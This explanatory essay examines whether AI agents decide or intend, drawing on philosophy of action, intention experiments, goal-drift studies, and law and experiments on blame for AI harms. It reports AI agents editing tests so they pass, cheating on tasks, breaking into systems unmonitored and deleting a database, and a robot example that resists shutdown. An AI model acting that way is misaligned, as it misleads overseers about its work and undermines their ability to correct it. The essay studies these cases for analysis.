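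In a 2005 experiment that resembles the tool-call interventions even more closely, Petter Johansson and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes the researchers used sleight of hand to give a person the rejected photograph, then asked why they had chosen it. People did not notice most of the swaps, and they explained a choice they had not made.

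Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) points out that people cannot see most of the processing in their own brains. It would therefore be unfair to require a chain of thought to report everything that affected an action. People can often meet a different standard, which is that their behaviour should change when the reason they gave no longer applies. For example, a programmer who says they are editing a test to fix a typo should leave it alone once a colleague confirms that the value is correct.

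Researchers can apply this standard more strictly to a model than to a person, because they can rerun the model 100 times from the same point, whereas a person remembers the first attempt. The typo explanation meets this standard if the coding agent stops editing the test when the programmer confirms the expected value, but not when she confirms an unrelated value. This holds even if the chain of thought left out something else that made the edit more likely.

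## Does deciding take goals and intentions, and do language-model agents have them?

Even if the apparent typo did move the coding agent to edit the test, the agent may not have decided in the commitment sense, because a reason can make an action more likely without the agent settling on anything. Philosophers disagree about what settling on an action involves. Alfred Mele, Michael Bratman and Elizabeth Anscombe have each given an influential answer, and an investigator would look for different evidence under each.

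### Forming an intention

For Mele, deciding to do something is the brief mental action of forming an intention to do it. Deliberation may come before the decision but isn't part of it. A review of his book *Aspects of Agency* quotes his description of the result as "a decision state", in which one is settled on acting or trying to act.

Mele distinguishes forming an intention from passively acquiring one. A commuter who boards her usual train intends to board it, but on an ordinary morning the question of whether to take it doesn't come up, so she doesn't decide to. If a strike stops the trains, she has to decide between the bus and her bicycle.

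By this standard, the coding agent decides only if it is at first unsettled whether it will repair the code, edit the test or ask the programmer, and the agent then does something that settles it. In the invented reruns, the chance of an edit jumped from 20% to 90% at the sixth sentence, which is what a change from unsettled to settled might look like. But reruns measure how likely an action is, not whether the agent intends it. A tired driver, for example, may be 90% likely to miss her exit without intending to. And if training had made the edit nearly certain from the first token, the agent would resemble the commuter on an ordinary morning, with no open question to settle.

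The review makes the search a little easier, because it implies that an investigator need not find a separate event in which the agent aims at deciding. People rarely set out to produce a decision. They set out to raise an arm, and in settling that the arm goes up they also settle that they decided to raise it. The reviewer also takes from the philosopher Helen Steward the idea that whoever settles a matter makes the difference to which option occurs. As with the selection sense, an agent whose action depends on a random draw meets this condition only if the sampler is part of the agent.

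### Keeping to a plan

Bratman (1987) examines how intentions affect later reasoning. He treats them as parts of plans, which people usually leave incomplete and fill in later. For example, a man may decide in March to paint his kitchen in May without yet choosing a colour. He then needs to choose one by May, and his intention rules out some options, such as lending his ladder to a neighbour when he will need it himself.

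If the coding agent had settled on changing the test, it would still have to work out which line to change and whether other tests use the same value. It would also reject any repair that would make the altered test fail. The agent that faced an unfixable bug in the earlier example sampled each action afresh, so it had no plan in Bratman's sense, however often it ended up editing the test.

Intentions also need some stability, because someone who reconsiders everything at every step gets nothing done, but they should still be open to revision after bad news. An investigator could test for this by waiting until the agent has written that it will change the expected value, then adding a comment to the next file it opens. In half the runs, the comment warns that the billing system relies on the old value, and in the other half it concerns the file's formatting. A committed agent should reconsider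 after the warning and carry on after the remark about formatting. If it reconsiders equally often in both cases, any new text may be enough to make it reconsider.

In a later paper, Bratman conjectures that the right account of stability may differ for machines and people. Someone designing a planner with limited computing power could choose whichever habits of reconsidering plans work best overall, but Bratman thinks a more restricted approach suits reflective planners like us. So an agent might be well designed even if it sticks to its plans for different reasons than a person would, and its stability alone would not show that it reasons about its plans as people do.

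### Knowing what one is doing

Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, holds that an action is intentional if a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies to it. The question still applies if the answer is "For no particular reason", but not if the answer is "I did not know I was doing that". She rejects the view that an inner act, or any other extra feature present when the person acts, makes a movement intentional.

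The same action can therefore be intentional under one description and not under another. In her best-known example, a man moves his arm, works a pump, fills a house's water tank and poisons the people inside. These are four descriptions of one action, and each gives his intention in doing what the one before it describes. The coding agent likewise replaces a number, changes the expected value, gets the test to pass and finishes the task, but it also leaves a bug in the program. If nothing in its prompt or earlier steps indicated that the code was faulty, it did not leave the bug intentionally, even if it changed the number intentionally.

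The case is less clear if the agent had the information but the bug made no difference to it. Anscombe imagines that the man at the pump knows about the poison but says he didn't care, because he was only doing his job. On her account, the poisoning is then not intentional. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) holds that, in a similar case, the man poisons the household intentionally although he doesn't intend to. On both views, showing that the coding agent registered the bug does not show that it intended to leave the bug there.

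Anscombe also holds that people can say what they are doing "without looking to see". She compares a man's shopping list with a list of what he buys, written by a detective who follows him. Thompson (1998) explains in *Intention* that if the detective's list does not match the basket, he corrects the list, whereas a shopper whose list does not match changes what is in the basket. Knowledge of one's own intentional action is like the shopper's list, because it guides the action instead of recording it.

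The comparison suggests an experiment in which an engineer alters the harness so that when the agent outputs a command to change a value to 42, the file ends up with 41. If the agent then opens the file and changes the 41 to 42, it is using its earlier output as a shopper uses a list. If it reports that it has changed the value to 41, it is behaving like the detective. A correction would be fairly weak evidence of practical knowledge, since a ten-line program could compare a request with a file and fix the difference, but a failure to correct the value would count strongly against it.

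An agent could also fail by giving a correct account of what it did, but from the wrong source. The model processes the whole transcript at every step, so it might base its account of an edit on the text of its own tool call, as a person might consult a diary. In the earlier experiment on line widths, Claude's answer about a line's length likewise did not come from whatever guided its line breaks.

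Other philosophers think that Anscombe asks too much even of people. *Practical Knowledge*, a chapter on the later sections of her book, argues that a person can do something intentionally without knowing that they are doing it. According to *How We Know What We're Doing*, people infer what they are doing from the evidence their intentions supply, though intentions are not themselves beliefs about what one will do. If that is right, an agent could infer what it is doing and still have an intention, provided that the inference starts from the intention and not from the transcript.

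Zhang and Varshney, in *Conceptualizing Agency*, think that no such experiment could help an AI system. They argue that people learn to give reasons in communities of conscious beings who share meanings, so an AI system's explanations are only "simulations of reason-giving". But the three criteria they draw from Anscombe don't mention consciousness. They require that the agent know what it is doing, know this without observation, and not need observation to explain why. Zhang and Varshney add consciousness when they argue that a "Why?" needs somebody who can take part in the exchange of reasons, and a reader who accepts Anscombe's account of intention could reject that addition.

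### Goals as a way of predicting

Daniel Dennett starts from the observer and distinguishes three ways to predict what a system will do. In the physical stance, the observer uses the system's physical make-up, and in the design stance, what someone built it to do. In the intentional stance, the observer treats the system as having beliefs and goals and works out what it would be rational for the system to do. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* points out that Dennett applies this last strategy to people, animals and machines.

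An engineer who takes the design stance towards the coding agent knows that the harness will run any valid tool call, but not which call the agent will make. If she supposes that the agent wants the test to pass and that it believes the file editor is blocked, she can predict that it will try the shell. But if being predictable in this way were enough to have goals, almost anything would have them unless someone fixed in advance which outcomes matter, because, as explained earlier, a utility function can be found to fit any behaviour.

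Goedecke argues that this stance has already proved successful with AI agents. He compares it with saying that Amazon "wants" something, which can be useful even if no employee feels that desire. He claims that people who expected human-like AI predicted coordinated, self-sacrificing agents as early as 2009, while their opponents were still mocking the idea of working agents in April 2025. He admits that comparing these predictions is partly unfair, because someone can misjudge how capable the systems will be without being wrong about how human-like they are.

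Describing an agent as human-like predicts little about what it will do, because people behave in many different ways. When programmers cannot pass a contradictory test, for example, some report the contradiction and others quietly change the test. In *Breaking Bad*, the agent nearly always cheated on one task. Picturing it as a cornered employee would have led to a better prediction than picturing it as a conscientious one. The better prediction comes from attributing a particular goal to the agent, not just from treating it as human-like.

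To check Goedecke's claim, two forecasters would have to write down their predictions before the agent runs. One would describe the agent as a person with beliefs and goals. The other would use only the results of past runs and facts about training, such as the developers having rewarded passing tests. If the agent has edited the test in 24% of past runs, the second forecaster can predict 24% and will probably do well as long as the task stays the same. The first might do better when the task changes, for example if the prompt says for the first time that reviewers will reject the edit. Goedecke mainly compares human-like descriptions with ones such as "multiplying floating-point numbers", which nobody uses to forecast an agent's behaviour.

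The philosopher Keith Frankish accepts the intentional stance toward language models but thinks we should ascribe only one desire to them, which is to play the game of human-like chat. *As our daily lives involve ever more sophisticated computers*, a post by Jessica on a statistics blog, quotes him as saying that the stance is the only way to interact with a language model "in any interesting way". On this view, a company that gives a retired model its own blog because the model asked for one mistakes a move in the game for a wish. Frankish thinks people are different because what they say is connected to the rest of their behaviour. Someone who is committed to a claim lets it guide what they do later, including when they are not talking.

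Frankish's limit is easier to apply to a chatbot than to a coding agent. If a coding agent writes that it will leave the tests alone, an engineer can check the files, which provides at least some of the outside corroboration that Frankish finds missing. The single desire he attributes to the model can also require others. A person who wants only to play chess still has to try to protect her king. Similarly, an agent that "wants" only to continue a coding session plausibly may need to try to make a test pass. Frankish could answer that this goal lasts only as long as the session, so we should not expect the agent to care about the program afterward.

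### An intention defined by what would change

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers engineers a definition of intention they can test. An agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action also been guaranteed to cause the outcome. Suppose Alice waters her plants and they grow. She intended their growth, because she would no longer want to water them if they were certain to grow anyway. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car as well. He didn't intend to destroy the car, because he would still want to start the fire if the car were certain to be destroyed anyway.

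Invented numbers show how this works for the coding agent. Suppose a passing test is worth 10 to it, and it subtracts 1 for the effort of editing the test and 4 for the effort of repairing the code. A repair works 60% of the time. Asking the programmer costs nothing, but she won't reply during the session, so the test stays broken. The expected utilities are then:

- Edit the test: 10 − 1 = 9
- Repair the code: 0.6 × 10 − 4 = 2
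- Ask the programmer: 0

Editing is the best option. To find out which results the agent intended, we take each result in turn, suppose that asking would also guarantee it, and check whether asking would then be worth at least 9.

| Outcome guaranteed if the agent asks | Utility of asking | Did the agent intend the outcome by editing? |
|---|---|---|
| The test passes | 10 | Yes |
| The expected value changes, so the test passes | 10 | Yes, as a means |
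| The bug reaches customers | 0 | No |

Under the paper's definition, an agent intends the means to its ends as well as the ends themselves. In one example, a robot that fetches coffee also intends to get the beans, work the espresso machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off before it has finished.

An agent may also act for several reasons, none of which is enough alone. Suppose the coding agent cannot ask, so its only alternative to an edit is a repair. If the repair were guaranteed to work, its utility would rise to 10 − 4 = 6, still less than the edit's 9. If it were guaranteed only to take as little effort as the edit, its utility would be 6 − 1 = 5. With both guarantees, its utility would be 10 − 1 = 9. Ward and colleagues look for the smallest set of outcomes that, when guaranteed, makes the alternative as good as the action taken, so here the agent intended both a passing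 test and an easy job. Which intentions it has depends partly on which alternatives the investigator lists.

What an agent intends also depends on its beliefs. In another of the paper's examples, Louis sets out to kill his uncle but is so nervous that he loses control of his car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. He does not intend this death, because he does not know who the pedestrian is. Similarly, if the coding agent's model of the project wrongly represented the test file as a scratch copy, the agent intended to change a scratch copy.

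Nobody can yet read a large model's beliefs and utilities reliably, so Ward and colleagues add a version that relies on behaviour. An experimenter guarantees an outcome in advance and checks whether the agent acts differently. For the coding agent, an engineer could arrange for the test to pass before the session begins and keep the rest of the prompt the same. If the agent stops editing the test, it intended the test to pass. Because the agent's outputs are sampled, she would have to compare how often it edits the test with and without this change, instead of relying on one run.

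The two versions provably agree if the agent always picks the best policy, whatever the investigator changes, and switches policies only when it gains by switching. Ward and colleagues argue that the language model GPT-4 comes close enough to meeting these conditions, since it adapts to many kinds of task. That is a large assumption, and their demonstrations do not establish it.

They first apply the behavioural version to two programs that play the video game CoinRun. One had been trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When researchers put the coin in front of it, it ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level, so it had not intended to get the coin, at least not as a sufficient reason for its route. The other had been trained with coins in many places. It changed its route when the coin moved, so it had intended to get the coin. Both programs ran right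 and reached the coin on ordinary levels, so nobody could have seen this difference there.

GPT-4's results are harder to interpret. When a user asked whether to chew aspirin during a suspected heart attack, GPT-4 told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By the definition, it had intended to get an ambulance sent. In another conversation, it was instructed to get the user to say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user said the word, but kept hinting if the user said "apple".

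The same method also gave a result that looks wrong. GPT-4 translated some French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the definition implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives. A likelier explanation is that the extra sentence drew attention to the text's subject. Telling a language model that an outcome is guaranteed also changes the wording of the prompt, which can change the answer for other reasons. The coding experiment would need a control for this, such as a note of similar length about an unrelated test that already passes.

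These conversations with a model from 2023 show how to use the definition, but they don't measure how often models have intentions. The definition is also permissive. A thermostat leaves the heating off if someone lights a fire that keeps the room at 19 degrees, so by the behavioural test it had intended to keep the room warm. The bank's threshold program would fail a similar test because it ignores changes in the bank's record of losses.

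Ward and colleagues also distinguish their notion from intentions for the future and from intentions as mental states. Their mathematics covers a single choice of policy, so an agent could meet their definition at every step without carrying a plan from one step to the next. Bratman would say that such an agent had committed to nothing. A positive result would support the claim that the edit depended on what it would achieve, but would give little support to the claim that the agent had settled on making the test pass.

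### Are the preferences stable, and do the plans last?

The expected-utility theorems described earlier apply only to preferences that are not circular. A model's preferences would be circular if it preferred a working repair to a quick pass, a quick pass to an honest report of failure, and an honest report of failure to a working repair.

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between many pairs of outcomes, then checked how well a single set of utilities explained the answers. More capable models were more consistent. For the largest, the chance that preferences among three outcomes were circular (A over B, B over C, C over A) fell below 1%. Random answers would be circular a quarter of the time, because three outcomes give three pairwise choices, and two of the eight possible patterns of answers are circular.

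This consistency is good evidence that the answers were not random, but weaker evidence that they came from goals. A model could reproduce a consistent ranking learned from human writing without ever acting on it. Consistency also depends on how researchers ask the questions. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), by Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, found that the cultural preferences of leading models changed considerably with the format of the questions. Answers can be free of circular preferences within one format and still change when the questions are reworded, so a sceptic can fairly ask which format, if any, reveals the model's own preferences.

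*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), by Tom Everitt and colleagues, measures how far models use their abilities in pursuit of a given goal. Everitt's team tested the abilities on smaller tasks, then compared each model's result on the full task with the result those abilities should have made possible. For example, a coding agent that can find a certain kind of bug 90% of the time when that is its whole task, but often doesn't look for it during a long repair, isn't fully using its ability. The researchers found that most of the models they tested, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, were not fully goal-directed, and that prompts designed to motivate the models made only a moderate difference.

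Bratman's account makes persistence over time especially important. Rauno Arike and colleagues, in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), gave agents a goal at the start of a task and then exposed them to competing objectives. The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. All the agents drifted to some extent, and more so as they became more inclined to continue patterns in the growing transcript. Developers have since released much more capable models, so the figure is a poor guide to how long a current agent would keep to its goal.

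Keeping to a goal for that long does not settle whether an agent can commit itself, because the goal usually remains in the prompt throughout. The model processes it again at each step, so the agent may be following a standing instruction instead of carrying out its own intention. A more demanding experiment would test a plan the agent chose itself, such as changing the expected value in five files. After the second file, the engineer would delete the sentence stating the plan, leave the edits in place and see whether the agent finished the job.

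Even a failure might not show that the agent lacks intentions, since people often keep part of a plan on paper. A cook who loses her notes halfway through preparing a banquet may forget what she had intended to serve. The question is whether the written plan functions as an intention, by leading the agent to work out means and rule out incompatible options, or whether each step just resembles what usually follows such a sentence. The experiment with the warning and the formatting remark would help answer this more than a count of tokens would.

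### Whether present systems are agents at all

Some philosophers deny that language-model systems can decide in this sense. The philosopher Luciano Floridi calls language models "intelligence-free agents", and van Lier objects that his notion of an agent is far too wide. An earlier paper he wrote with J. W. Sanders defines an agent as a system that starts some change in its environment, so a person and an earthquake are both agents. Van Lier also argues that a chatbot produces meaningful text only together with the person who writes the prompt and checks the result. In her view, the two form a collaborative agent in which the person supplies the intelligence. Her account fits someone drafting a letter with a chatbot better than it fits the agents that broke into Hugging Face. According to Salvaggio, OpenAI let those agents run without monitoring.

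van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024), in *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, turn her idea that things can be "up to" an agent into a fuller theory. It is up to a cat whether it pushes a glass off the table, but not whether it sheds hair. What an agent does depends on its environment, on its repertoire of possible actions and on what it has learned and done as an individual. Its actions then change all three. An agent also develops new goals while pursuing those it started with. A capuchin monkey that has learned from other monkeys to crack food open with a stone may go on to try the stone on everything it finds.

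They don't require consciousness or life, so their conditions allow for an artificial agent. But they conclude that the language-model systems of the time were not yet agents, because developers had prepared them for particular uses and prescribed what they should learn. The coding agent would probably fail because of its history, since each session starts from the same weights and is unaffected by what happened in earlier ones. If the harness kept notes that the agent wrote for itself, and those notes led it to take up aims that no programmer had given it, it would come much closer to meeting the theory's conditions.

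Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil say a case can be made for calling the characters in Smallville genuine agents within their simulation. Joon Sung Park and colleagues created Smallville, a simulated town in which a language model controls each character. One character, Eddy Lin, starts with a paragraph describing him as a musician who loves to explore new styles. He then stores memories of what happens to him, and these influence his later plans. Park and colleagues themselves denied that the characters were genuine agents and compared them with animated Disney characters. The characters also sometimes retrieved the wrong memory or invented events, which matters for a theory that gives an individual's history so much weight.

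In the July 2026 version of their paper, Chai and Railton treat agency as a profile of capacities that come in degrees, with no threshold. They say current AI agents have goals that guide their choices and can form and evaluate plans. But humans still specify most of those goals, so the systems choose only subgoals and ways of carrying them out, whereas people and animals also revise their final goals. Chai and Railton also say the systems' ability to work out what would happen in hypothetical situations is still "relatively shallow".

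A person can decide how to pursue a goal that someone else set. An employee whose manager tells her to cut costs can still decide which supplier to drop. The coding agent is in the same position on this point, because its edit was a choice of means. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil could reply that the employee brings her own aims and history to the task. They also think a threshold matters because people trust agents in ways they do not trust machines, and someone who trusts a machine in that way when it has only a few agent-like features may leave out safeguards. That is a reason to use the word "agent" carefully, but it is not evidence about whether a particular edit followed from an intention.

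Wong, in *Interrogating artificial agency*, thinks both sceptics and AI researchers have moved too quickly. Sceptics dismiss talk of AI doing things as a manner of speaking, like saying that a volcano destroyed a village, while AI researchers assume that their systems are agents. Wong says we need to ask first whether an AI system can act at all, and only then whether a particular piece of behaviour was its action. One way to answer the first question is to study the architecture of undisputed agents and look for something similar in the machine. The other is to observe the system's behaviour, as a biologist would with an unfamiliar animal.

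Much of the disagreement is over whether to start with what sort of system is acting, as Anscombe's followers and van Lier do, or with how it behaves, as Dennett and Ward and colleagues do. Someone who doubts that a system can act will not be persuaded when it passes a behavioural test, since on that view there is no action for the test to explain. But if this critic requires an agent to be able to give reasons in language, most animals fail that requirement too, and Wong reports that philosophers have recently attacked it as chauvinistic.

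One argument that language models may have intentions relies on a weak sense of the word. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes a dispute that began with Montemayor, who discussed GPT-3, a model from 2020. He argues that language models have no communicative intentions, because they have no communicative goals and cannot take part in a joint purpose. Attah answers that they may have such intentions in a weak sense that requires only "degrees of freedom within a system of choices". The review finds no strong evidence that AI systems genuinely have intentionality or the forms of agency that people ascribe to them. Attah's claim is compatible with this conclusion, because a system can have many possible outputs and produce one of them without being settled on anything. His weak sense of intention is very close to the selection sense of "decide", and Montemayor could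 grant that language models decide in that sense without giving up his argument.

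## Does saying "the AI decided" shift blame away from people?

Saying that an AI agent "decided" to do something harmful can sound like an excuse for the people behind it. Its makers and users can still be responsible even if the AI did decide. But people who hear that the AI decided might blame its makers and users less, whether or not they should, and finding out whether this happens takes experiments.

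### Employees, dogs and AI agents

Suppose a courier sees the lights change, weighs the risk against her delivery time, drives through on red and hits a cyclist. She decided to do it in every sense of the word, but her employer will usually have to pay as well, because the law makes employers answer for what their staff do in the course of their work. The employer could not avoid this by saying that the courier decided. Similarly, a dog that bites a postman could have barked instead, but its owner has to answer for the bite because the dog can't be sued.

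To conclude from "the AI decided" that its makers are not responsible, one must also assume that only the decider can be responsible. But the courier's employer and the dog's owner are both responsible for decisions they did not make. Even if the law came to treat an AI system as answerable in its own right, its makers could remain answerable too, as the employer does alongside the courier.

Goedecke makes a similar point about the agents that broke into Hugging Face. If overenthusiastic interns at OpenAI had done it, he writes, people could blame OpenAI without having to argue that interns are stochastic. He concludes that whether AI agents are human-like is "entirely unrelated" to whether their makers are at fault.

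An employer can sometimes escape liability by showing that an employee was on a "frolic", meaning doing something unconnected with the job. If AI agents counted as employees, companies might try this defence. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an article by the American law firm Dickinson Wright, explains why they would struggle. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, not as a legal agent. Calling the system a tool therefore weakens the company's position. This legal classification would hold even if the program had carefully compared its options.

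A law can also recognize that a program selected an outcome and still specify who is responsible for it. Australian migration law, for example, treats a program's visa decision as the minister's own.

### Air Canada's chatbot

Air Canada tried to avoid responsibility for its chatbot's statements in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt looked on the airline's website for a reduced bereavement fare. The site's chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The airline's policy, on a page that the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after the trip. An employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Air Canada still did not give Moffatt a partial refund.

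Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which he called "a remarkable submission". The separate-entity phrase is Rivers's, though people who retell the case often credit Air Canada with the theory. The airline's own argument was broader and would also have excused it for what a human employee told a customer.

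Rivers held that Air Canada was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or a fixed page. He ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. He did not need to determine whether the chatbot had selected its answer from several, and Air Canada had told him nothing about how the chatbot worked.

Air Canada lost because Moffatt established negligent misrepresentation, which required more than showing that the chatbot belonged to the airline. Rivers found that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have a better defence, but that defence would depend on what the company did, whether or not the chatbot decided anything.

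### When nobody intended the harm

Legal responsibility is harder to assign when no person intended the harm. The law firm Dickinson Wright points out that hacking laws generally require intentional or knowing conduct, which is hard to prove against a company that did not know what its agent was doing. Nobody can prosecute the agent either.

In such cases, "the agent decided" may be shorthand for saying that nobody at the company ordered or foresaw the act, which does bear on responsibility. The company would still need evidence for that claim. An agent can select an action that its operator fully expected, just as a courier can run a red light to meet a schedule that her employer knew she couldn't otherwise keep. And a company that didn't foresee the act may have been careless in not looking for the risk. A nonprofit group suing OpenAI over its agents' conduct says the company can't escape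 the consequences by claiming that "an AI did it". OpenAI is contesting the suit.

On 1 October 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would close part of this gap. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, it would extend parts of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law, to two groups:

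- Operators would be liable if they knowingly ran an AI agent that "recklessly causes" hacking damage or loss.
- Developers would be liable, in criminal as well as civil law, if they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

The U.S. attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue to stop them. Hawley's press release, which Targeted News Service carried, uses the word "announced", while Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that the senators had introduced the bill. The bill had not become law when Dickinson Wright described it.

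MeriTalk's headline says that the bill would hold AI agents liable, but the bill is aimed at the people and companies behind them. The summary of the operators' offence is also unclear about whether the agent or the operator has to be reckless. In law, recklessness usually means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, so the answer determines whether a prosecutor would need evidence that the agent registered the risk or evidence about a person. Hawley seems to mean the operator. He wrote in a newspaper article, quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, that users should be liable when they "deploy the agents in a reckless way". Courts would go by the words of the statute, so the drafters need to make clear whose recklessness counts.

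Hawley's own language is evidence against the logical claim, because he described the agents as the attackers and still blamed the companies. "These AI agents are committing cyberattacks," he said, adding that the companies that design them had "better be on the hook".

Companies can also pass on responsibility without saying anything about who decided. Dickinson Wright reports that the commercial terms of one of the largest AI providers now make the business customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. A customer who signs such terms accepts that responsibility whether or not the provider calls the AI an "agent".

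### The critics' case

Most critics of the phrase worry about how people will react to it. *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026), a commentary from the American think tank Brookings, argues that "AI makes a decision" blurs the difference between producing an output and deciding to use it. People choose the training data, the objectives, the thresholds and where to deploy the system. According to the commentary, saying that a system "decided" makes it less clear who is responsible than saying that a company set up, tested and released a model it knew had weaknesses. It recommends that laws describe systems with verbs such as "classify", "score" and "rank", and keep "decide" for human or institutional acts with legal or material effects.

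This advice works well for a credit score, where a bank receives the number and refuses the loan. It is harder to follow when an agent deletes a company's database, because the agent causes the material effect itself, with no person acting in between. A report could still name earlier human decisions, such as an engineer's giving the agent permission to delete things. But someone reading only about that decision would not learn that the agent had other ways to continue its task.

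Armin Ronacher, the creator of the web framework Flask, objects to the word "agent" as well as to "decided". In *Clanker* (2026), he writes that an agent in the everyday sense can decide, represent someone and take the blame, but a language model calling tools in a loop cannot be responsible for anything. He says that if his coding tool opens a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code), he opened it. He thinks sentences such as "The agent decided" make it easier to move responsibility into "some undefined void".

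*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* describes an extreme version of this concern, in which companies evade blame by attributing failures to their AI "agent". Its example is people discussing a self-driving car's poor judgement when the car's developers, manufacturer or operators are responsible.

These critics often object to two things at once. "The agent decided to delete the database" uses a verb that suggests a mind, and it mentions no people. "The agent deleted the database" removes "decided" but still mentions no people, while "The agent, which an engineer had given permission to delete files, decided to delete the database" keeps "decided" and mentions a person. If readers blame the company less after reading the first sentence, the cause might be the missing people and not the word "decided". A good experiment would vary the two separately.

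### What experiments on wording have found

*Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), an early experiment by Ziv Epstein and colleagues, suggests that wording can affect how people divide responsibility for AI art. When the researchers described the AI as an agent instead of a tool, participants gave less responsibility to the artist who used it and more to the technologist who developed it. The human-like description therefore moved responsibility from one person to another, and did not simply take it away from people. People may divide blame for an accident differently from credit for a painting.

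Nanna Inie and colleagues (2024) measured trust rather than blame. They showed 954 people descriptions of fictitious AI products, some in human-like terms and some not, and found no overall difference in trust. This doesn't show whether human-like wording shifts blame, because someone can trust a product less and still hold its maker fully responsible when it fails.

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested blame more directly. The researchers recruited American participants online between January and May 2026 and analysed the answers of the 815 who passed a reading test. Participants read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems (software that suggests products or videos). The researchers had edited real articles into two versions. One said that nobody fully understands how language models "think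 and make the decisions they do", and the other that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

Before and after reading, participants saw short stories about harm, including one in which a restaurant's chatbot gave a customer the wrong opening hours. They ranked the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system from most to least responsible.

The human-like wording had no substantial effect on these rankings or on participants' other views about AI. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit "no effect" with how well they fit an effect. The results favoured no effect or at most a small one, which is stronger evidence than failing to find a difference. A separate group's views did change substantially after they read articles warning that AI could be catastrophic, so a single session of reading could influence people.

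The non-human-like version also did some of what Brookings recommends. The original text said that recommender systems strongly influence what people buy, while the edited text said that companies use the systems to influence people. Mentioning the companies did not make a substantial difference either.

There are still several ways in which an effect on blame could exist:

- The groups were large enough to detect moderate effects but not very small ones. There were 366 people in the human-like groups and 352 in the others, so a 95% interval for the difference between them would extend about 0.15 standard deviations either way. (A standard deviation measures how widely individual answers vary.)
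- Rankings are a coarse measure. A participant who moves from assigning 60% of the blame to the developer and 20% to the AI to assigning 45% and 30% will still rank the developer first.
- Participants read general articles about AI and then judged unrelated incidents. Nobody compared "the agent decided to delete the database" with "the agent deleted the database" in an account of the same incident.
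- Reading such language every day for years might have an effect that a few pages don't have, as Hou and colleagues acknowledge.

So the experiment is good evidence that human-like language in an explanatory article does not quickly change whom people blame, but it is weaker evidence about how a sentence in an incident report affects blame.

A more direct test would give readers an account of a deleted database in four versions, with or without the word "decided" and with or without a sentence about the engineer's permissions. Readers would rate the blame due to the AI, the engineer and the company on separate scales, so that blaming one more would not force them to blame another less. They could also say how much compensation the company should pay. If "decided" affects blame, ratings should differ between versions that are otherwise identical.

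### Where does blame placed on an AI go?

Other researchers have kept the wording fixed and studied how people divide blame when an AI system is involved. In experiments reported in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), participants judged stories in which an AI system acted with more or less agency. Their ratings of causality and blame for the AI and its human user differed between the low-agency and medium-agency stories, but their ratings for the developer did not. Adding a developer to the story lowered the ratings for the user and left those for the AI largely unchanged. This suggests that people still hold developers responsible when they think the AI played a leading part, and that a second human may do more than the AI to relieve the user of blame.

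In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 American mock jurors to divide fault in accidents involving generative AI. In one story, criminals cloned a woman's voice from her TikTok videos to stage a fake kidnapping. Jurors first divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the AI's user, its deployer and the AI system itself. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot be at fault, and asked them to divide the 100% again among the other three.

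About 36% of the jurors initially gave the AI some of the fault. When these jurors had to reassign it, in 27% to 73% of cases they gave some of it to the victim or the user instead of giving it all to the deployer. Nguyen and colleagues call this "blame leakage".

The range is wide because leakage was calculated in different ways. Suppose a juror gives 30% of the fault to the AI, 40% to the deployer, 20% to the user and 10% to the victim. If she removes the AI and keeps the other shares in the same proportions, the victim's share rises to 10/70, or about 14%. That counts as leakage if the measure is the victim's share of the total fault, but not if it is the victim's fault relative to the deployer's and the user's.

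Either way, the change can cost the victim money. If the loss is $100,000 and compensation is reduced in proportion to fault, a victim with 14% of the fault recovers $86,000, compared with $90,000 if the deployer had taken over all the AI's share. Under contributory negligence, a stricter doctrine, a victim with any fault recovers nothing, so one whose share rose from 0 to 5% would lose the whole $100,000.

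Nguyen and colleagues suggest making everyone who deploys or uses generative AI without reasonable care jointly liable, so that the victim could make any one of them pay the full compensation due. This would protect the victim if one defendant has no money, but it would not restore compensation the victim lost by being partly at fault.

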